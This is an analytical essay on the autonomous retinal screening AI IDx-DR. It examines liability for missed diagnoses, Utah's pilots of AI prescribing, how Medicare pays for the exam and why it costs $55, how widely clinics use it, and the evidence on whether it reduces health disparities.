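A disease that IDx-DR missed would probably fall outside both situations, because coming back in a year is standard advice after a negative test, and the American Diabetes Association's standards of care have included this kind of AI since 2020. If so, ordinary malpractice law already protects most doctors who rely on the software, whatever its maker promises. The promise matters more to the patient whose disease was missed. If the doctor acted reasonably and the company tested its system well, that patient may have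 nobody to claim from unless the company has agreed to pay for errors regardless of fault.

The paper describes ways in which a developer "could be" liable, for example by testing a system on its training data, but unlike Abràmoff's lecture, it doesn't treat creator liability as part of what autonomy means. It also warns that physicians may still face claims if they review or use an autonomous system's results. In a Digital Diagnostics (2023) press release about the paper, Abràmoff presented liability as a way of "facilitating increased access to high-quality innovation". In other words, doctors are more likely to use an AI if somebody else is responsible for its mistakes.

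Some critics worry that liability will push doctors to defer to machines. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* notes that physicians may come to be at fault for ignoring an assistive tool once it becomes standard. There is some evidence for this. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a Brown University experiment in which 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 56.3% when no AI was involved, 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed, and 48.8% when participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms.

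The 2023 paper's advice to trust a validated system doesn't remove this pressure and may add to it. Abràmoff's model avoids part of the problem, because a primary care doctor has no reading of their own that could conflict with the software's. But a doctor who ignored a positive result from IDx-DR would be in much the same position as the radiologist.

European law doesn't transfer responsibility automatically either. According to the review *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*, EU law does not adjust liability to how autonomous a system is, although in 2017 the European Parliament recommended taking autonomy into account.

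US courts have not yet settled who is responsible when an AI is wrong. Saenz and colleagues expected clarity only after judges had decided some cases. In June 2026, Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that the courts had not decided whether an AI company bears a doctor's responsibility, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

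### Utah's trials of AI prescribing

Mello was talking about Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah. The trial covers about 190 drugs, most of them low-risk. At first, a physician reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacist, so the AI is not yet autonomous in Abràmoff's sense. Later, if the company meets its targets and the state agrees, the AI can send renewals directly to the pharmacist.

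Utah assigns responsibility differently from Abràmoff. Every prescription there carries the name of a licensed physician, even when the AI has acted alone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that patients keep their right to sue for malpractice, and that companies must insure themselves or set aside their own funds to cover claims. Companies' terms of service also can't broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

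Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025, the state's licensing division won't discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, provided the physician has no direct contact with the patient. The state gives up only its own power to discipline, so a patient could still sue the physician. Abràmoff would presumably object, since the physician's name is on a decision the physician may not have made.

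Utah's medical licensing board objected for other reasons. It complained that medical professionals had not reviewed the proposal beforehand and called for the trial's immediate suspension, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*. State officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill.

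*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state has since let an AI from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne, with physician review in three stages. This is closer to what IDx-DR does, because the AI assesses a new problem rather than renewing a doctor's earlier decision. The same rules on insurance and the named physician apply.

On 24 November 2026, Utah officials published a draft law that comes much closer to Abràmoff's position. According to Nonalgorithmic, it would let a patient sue whoever controls an autonomous clinical AI, including the developer, for malpractice as if they were a health care provider. A clinician who acted on a wrong result would be presumed to have met the standard of care if nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error, though a patient's lawyer could challenge that presumption.

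IDx-DR would probably count as autonomous under the draft, which doesn't consider a review meaningful if the clinician has too little information to judge the result. Its maker could then be liable much "like a doctor". But the draft also treats anyone who can in practice deploy, configure or disable a system as controlling it, which might include the clinic. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of the parties in control. That would protect patients if the company ran out of money, but a clinic could end up paying for a misdiagnosis that Abràmoff says is not its responsibility.

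## Who should pay for autonomous AI, and whom does he say it helps?

Abràmoff wants health insurers to pay for each AI exam, at a fraction of what they pay an eye doctor. He says this would help people with diabetes who don't get their eyes checked, especially minority and rural patients.

### A fee with no doctor's work in it

Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, prices services in relative value units (RVUs). Separate units cover the physician's work, the practice's expenses and its liability insurance. Private insurers often base their fees on Medicare's. To bill for a service, a clinic normally needs a CPT code, an entry in the American Medical Association's list of procedures.

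An IDx-DR exam involves no physician work. "There's no RVUs for this," Abràmoff told Frist on A Second Opinion Podcast. However, the exam lacks only the RVUs for physician work, and Medicare can still pay for the software as a practice expense.

The first payment solution was temporary and came within seven weeks of the FDA's authorization in 2018. Clinics could bill for only the technical component of an existing code that wasn't written for AI. On 28 May 2019, Abràmoff briefed lawmakers on payment in the hearing room of the Senate Finance Committee, which oversees Medicare. He told Frist that an investor in medical AI faces two risks: the trial may fail, or it may succeed and nobody will pay for the product. Without a payment model, he said, research and development would dry up.

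The AMA's CPT panel accepted a code for autonomous retinal exams the same month. Abràmoff said the panel discussed the missing work units at length, but he couldn't describe the discussion because he had signed nondisclosure agreements.

The code, 92229, took effect in January 2021 without a national price, so Medicare's regional contractors set their own. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Medicare Carrier Underprices New AI Screening Code*, several paid the $54.51 the Academy had recommended, but the contractor for Kentucky and Ohio paid less. In January 2022, Medicare introduced a national rate of $45 to $64, depending on location. Abràmoff told the gastroenterologists that he had proposed $55 and that this was "sort of where we ended up". The standard national payment is lower, at $46.76, according to Corcoran Consulting Group's *Ophthalmic Imaging CPT Codes and Payment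 Data* (2026).

### Where the $55 came from

Around early 2020, Abràmoff told Frist that the best way to price autonomous AI was to charge a percentage of what a doctor gets for a similar task. Insurers would save money immediately, and the business would still be workable for AI companies.

Abràmoff published a fuller justification with Roehrenbeck and other colleagues in June 2022. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* compares five methods and includes a warning that Abràmoff, as an AI creator, may be biased toward payment for AI.

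| Method | Basis for the price | The paper's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | Later costs that the exam avoids, such as treating disease found late | Unlikely to save money |
| Substitution | What insurers now pay a doctor for the service | Unlikely to save money |
| Access-maximizing | What insurers now spend on the exam, spread over everyone who needs it | Preferred |
| Marginal cost | The cost of one more exam | Wouldn't sustain the developer |
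| Total cost of ownership | Development and running costs together | Only the wealthiest health systems could afford it |

The preferred method multiplies the current payment per exam by the share of patients who get one. The paper uses $175, the median Medicare payment for an eye exam in 2015, and a share of 30%. Out of 1,000 patients, 300 get the exam, and Medicare pays $52,500 in total. Spread over all 1,000 patients, that is $52.50 each, which the paper rounds up to $55.

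The result is still a percentage of the doctor's fee, as he had told Frist, but he now gives a reason for the percentage. He had presented an earlier form of the framework at the 2019 briefing, so the two explanations probably differ more in emphasis than in substance. He also told Frist that cost mattered but "access I think is the key". As evidence, he said that about half of patients complete the blood test for long-term sugar control when sent to a lab, compared with 95% when the clinic can do it on the spot.

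Medicare pays the clinic rather than the company. If the company charged a clinic the full $55, the clinic would lose about $8 on each exam at the 2026 rate, before paying its own staff.

### How many people miss the exam?

The price depends heavily on the share of patients who already get an exam, and Abràmoff has used different figures for that share. With the 15% he quoted to Frist for Medicare patients, the formula would give a price of $26.25 instead of $52.50.

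The 15% probably doesn't describe Medicare patients, most of whom are older than 64. In his March 2020 interview with Delmendo, Abràmoff attributed the figure to insured patients aged 10 to 64, citing a 2019 study by Benoit and colleagues. The pricing paper cites the same study, along with federal survey figures, for its 30%.

Other estimates are higher. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* cites research in which 50–60% of Medicare patients with diabetes had yearly exams, as did 30–40% of patients in smaller health systems and low-income urban populations. The Medicare range would put the price at $87.50 to $105. A review by the insurer Anthem, *Clinical UM Guideline*, gives 11% to 71% for the US as a whole. The 15% figure makes the need for IDx-DR look greater, but it would have justified only half the price he asked for.

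His count of people who go blind also varies. In the 2019 Innovation Iowa interview *Coralville startup becomes the first FDA-authorized artificial intelligence diagnostics system*, he said about 25,000 Americans go blind from diabetic retinopathy. When Frist used that number a year or so later, Abràmoff corrected it to 50,000 a year, citing "the most recent studies" without naming them. The lower figure is better supported. His trial paper puts the number who lose vision at more than 24,000 a year, though losing vision isn't necessarily the same as going blind.

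### Does it save money?

An AI exam costs less than a visit to an eye doctor. In April 2022, Abràmoff and Seth Rainford, then the company's president, appeared on The Race to Value Podcast's *Leveraging Autonomous AI to Close Care Gaps and Improve Quality and Equity* (2022). According to the episode notes, the AI widens access "at one-third of the cost". This roughly matches the paper's figures, since $55 is 31% of $175.

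Total spending is another matter, because the AI is supposed to reach people who now go without an exam, and some of them will need a specialist. The pricing paper leaves these later costs out. They can be added to the earlier example of 1,000 people, in which 100 have more than mild retinopathy and IDx-DR refers 171. Suppose that everyone referred attends, that each specialist visit costs $175, and that eye doctors miss nothing:

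| | Eye doctors only, 30% attend | IDx-DR for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| First exams | $52,500 | $55,000 |
| Visits after referral | – | $29,925 |
| Total | $52,500 | $84,925 |
| People found with disease | 30 | 87 |
| Cost per person found | $1,750 | $976 |

Spending rises by 62%, but each case costs much less to find. That may be a good use of money, particularly if early treatment prevents expensive treatment later. But the "immediate cost saving" he described to Frist happens only when the AI replaces an exam the patient would have had anyway.

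The saving also depends on which doctor's service the AI replaces. In 2026, Medicare pays $30.39 when a doctor interprets retinal photographs remotely, according to Corcoran Consulting Group, so the AI exam costs about 54% more. The Race to Value notes include the reply that reading the photographs remotely delays the referral.

Parikh and Helmchen (2022), in *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine*, object to paying for each use of AI because it may encourage overuse, as it has with other medical devices. They suggest alternatives such as paying for better outcomes, limiting payment for a new AI to a fixed period, or rewarding developers who reduce bias. Venkatesh, Raza and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging reimbursement strategies to guide value-based adoption and utilization of medical AI*, consider payment per use feasible for early products.

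Overuse is a smaller danger with an exam that most patients should have every year. A more serious weakness is that the clinic earns the same fee whether or not a patient with a positive result ever sees a specialist. The quality scores that affect payments to clinics and health plans have the same weakness. An IDx-DR exam counts toward the share of diabetes patients examined even if no treatment follows. The main US scoring system sets a target of at least 80% for that share.

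### How widely clinics use it

In 2019, Abràmoff told Innovation Iowa that the company had "more than eight" contracts. He told Frist that he expected 2020 to be a year of "very rapid adoption". By 2026, the manufacturer was reporting more than 1,000 clinics, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

Billing records suggest that use is growing from a low base. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* counts 157,956 Medicare claims for AI services of all kinds in 2023, up from 4,135 in 2018. Tests for coronary artery disease reached the most patients over those six years, nearly 100,000. AI that reads electrocardiograms came second, with almost 40,000. The retinal code, which also covers IDx-DR's competitors, must therefore have been used for fewer patients than that in its first three years.

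A study of health records found little use of the code outside Medicare too. It covered 107 million patients at 62 health care organizations (Sylvia, 2024, *AI imaging helps enhance early diabetic retinopathy detection and improve patient outcomes*). Fewer than 5% of the patients with diabetes had retinal imaging of any kind, and AI accounted for very little of it, according to Ophthalmology Times' *Study examines the use of AI-based detection of diabetic retinopathy*.

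Low fees may be one reason. Retinal Physician's *Reimbursement for Teleophthalmology for Remote Diabetic Eye Screening* reports that Medicare rejected the value recommended by an AMA committee, and that the Academy of Ophthalmology feared low payments would limit access. Digital Diagnostics was happier with the national rate, which it took as a sign that developing AI within an ethical framework and validating it rigorously was "worth it". AJMC (2026) describes a Canadian cost study that used the US rate as a reference price because Canada has no fee of its own for AI screening.

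In 2020, Abràmoff told Delmendo that IDx-DR was in use at large health systems, independent practices, endocrinology clinics, diabetes education centers, retail clinics and federally qualified health centers, but he didn't say how many of each. The federally qualified health centers matter most for his argument about access, because they serve many poor patients. They generally receive one payment for a whole Medicare or Medicaid visit, so they earn no separate fee for adding the eye exam. The CPT code therefore gives the weakest incentive to some of the clinics whose patients most need the exam.

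### What he means by equity

Abràmoff uses "equity" to mean both fair access to care and equally good results for different groups of patients. He was talking about both by 2019. He told Innovation Iowa that patients at a clinic in New Mexico, one of the pivotal trial's sites, went blind because the nearest ophthalmologist was a four-hour drive away. In the same interview, he said that developers who worried about racial bias had to train their algorithms on "all the different varieties of what retinas look like".

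Speaking with Frist, he presented imageability as a measure of equity. He said an AI could be perfectly accurate for 1% of the population and still be useless to 30 million people of different races, ethnicities and ages, so IDx-DR had to work for the vast majority.

That is a good reason to report imageability, but a high overall figure doesn't show that failures are spread evenly across groups. In the pivotal trial, Black participants were overrepresented among the people without a full result, though the software was not the only cause. The pricing paper says the trial confirmed that sensitivity and specificity were free of racial, ethnic and sex bias. But only 198 people in the analysis had the disease, so the sensitivity estimate for each group is based on few people, and the trial could have missed a real difference.

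By the August 2022 lecture, access had become Abràmoff's main theme. He called health disparities the most important problem autonomous AI could solve, and said he would keep returning to them because they had been "gaining a lot of attention recently". He showed maps in which diabetes was most common in the Southeast but ophthalmologists were concentrated elsewhere. He said minority patients face a "trifecta" of more diabetes, worse outcomes and fewer eye exams.

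A shortage of specialists is only part of the explanation. At the American Academy of Ophthalmology's October 2026 meeting, Grayson Armstrong of Mass General Brigham said people would assume that a city like Boston had enough doctors and technology to deal with disparities (Bonavitacola, 2026, *AAO 2026*). He used case studies to show how AI could help. An exam during an ordinary diabetes visit can help in Boston as well as in New Mexico because it also spares patients a second appointment.

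The company contrasts this approach with "glamour AI". The Race to Value notes apply the phrase to IBM's Watson, which became famous for winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and then failed in health care. In this account, IBM began with a spectacle instead of a medical problem. Digital Diagnostics' *Policy in Motion*, a summary of Abràmoff's appearance on the Health Horizons podcast, similarly puts "meaningful outcomes for patients" ahead of FDA clearance, payment and liability.

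Good intentions don't prevent bias, and Abràmoff told the gastroenterologists about an AI that had made disparities worse. Ziad Obermeyer had studied the software, which health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It gave Black patients the same risk score as White patients who were less sick, which halved the number of Black patients it selected. The software used patients' predicted costs as a stand-in for how ill they were, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs.

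Abràmoff used the study to show that public fears about AI were valid. The study also supports his insistence on checking an AI against what happens to patients, because the software was built to predict the wrong thing, which more varied training data wouldn't have fixed. IDx-DR avoids that error because it looks for damage to the retina, but its benefits could still be unequal if some groups are less able to get treatment afterward.

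### Are disparities "being removed"?

Near the end of the lecture, Abràmoff said that randomized trials, which he didn't name, now showed "health disparities are being removed because of autonomous AI", and that clinical outcomes were improving.

The closest match is a trial he reported with Wolf, Channa and other colleagues in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024). If he meant this trial, he spoke too early, because the last participants joined in June 2022 and the researchers followed them until December, four months after the lecture.

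The trial took place at two diabetes clinics in Baltimore. The researchers randomly assigned 164 patients aged 8 to 21 to either an IDx-DR exam on the spot or a referral to an eye doctor with a scripted explanation of why the exam mattered. The FDA had authorized the system only for adults, so a retina specialist also checked the pictures. All 81 patients in the AI group completed the exam. In the referral group, 18 of 82 (22%) did so within six months.

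This is strong evidence that an exam during the visit reaches more people than a referral does. But the AI group took the exam at the visit where they joined the study, so the design nearly guaranteed a rate close to 100%. Taking the pictures in the clinic and having a doctor read them elsewhere might have worked as well, and Wolf and colleagues recommend testing that comparison.

The evidence on disparities is weaker. Of the 35 participants who had never had an eye exam before the trial, 22 were Black. In the referral group, however, 10 of roughly 32 Black participants completed the exam, compared with 6 of roughly 42 White participants. The AI raised the rate for everyone, but Black patients were not at a disadvantage during the trial that it could have reduced. Wolf and colleagues write only that the technology "could have the potential to reduce health disparities" and that this needs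 further study.

They also report that 64% of patients with a positive AI result went on to see an eye doctor, against 22% of the referral group. The first figure covers only 25 patients, 16 of whom went, and all had just heard that they might have eye disease. The second covers everyone sent for a routine exam. Judging by the specialist's review, only about 10 of the 25 had the disease. The nine who didn't go were more likely to be Black and to have Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, but the numbers were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. If that pattern held in a larger group, the AI would close the gap in who gets examined but still leave a gap in who gets treated.

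A trial in Rwanda tests the effect of an immediate result more fairly, because everyone in it had their eyes photographed. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that an AI picked out 275 of 827 patients for referral. The researchers randomly assigned patients to hear the AI's result immediately or wait for a person to grade the pictures. In the first group, 51.5% attended their referral, compared with 39.6% in the second. This supports the argument that remote reading loses patients through delay, though Wolf and colleagues describe the AI as assistive. Attendance was higher among rural patients, but the trial did not measure whether disparities in eyesight became smaller.

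Other evidence came after the lecture. In 2023, Abràmoff published a second randomized trial, on the productivity of specialist clinics. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* (2024) reports gains for underserved patients. According to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's announcement, *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026), people who received AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend specialist follow-up.
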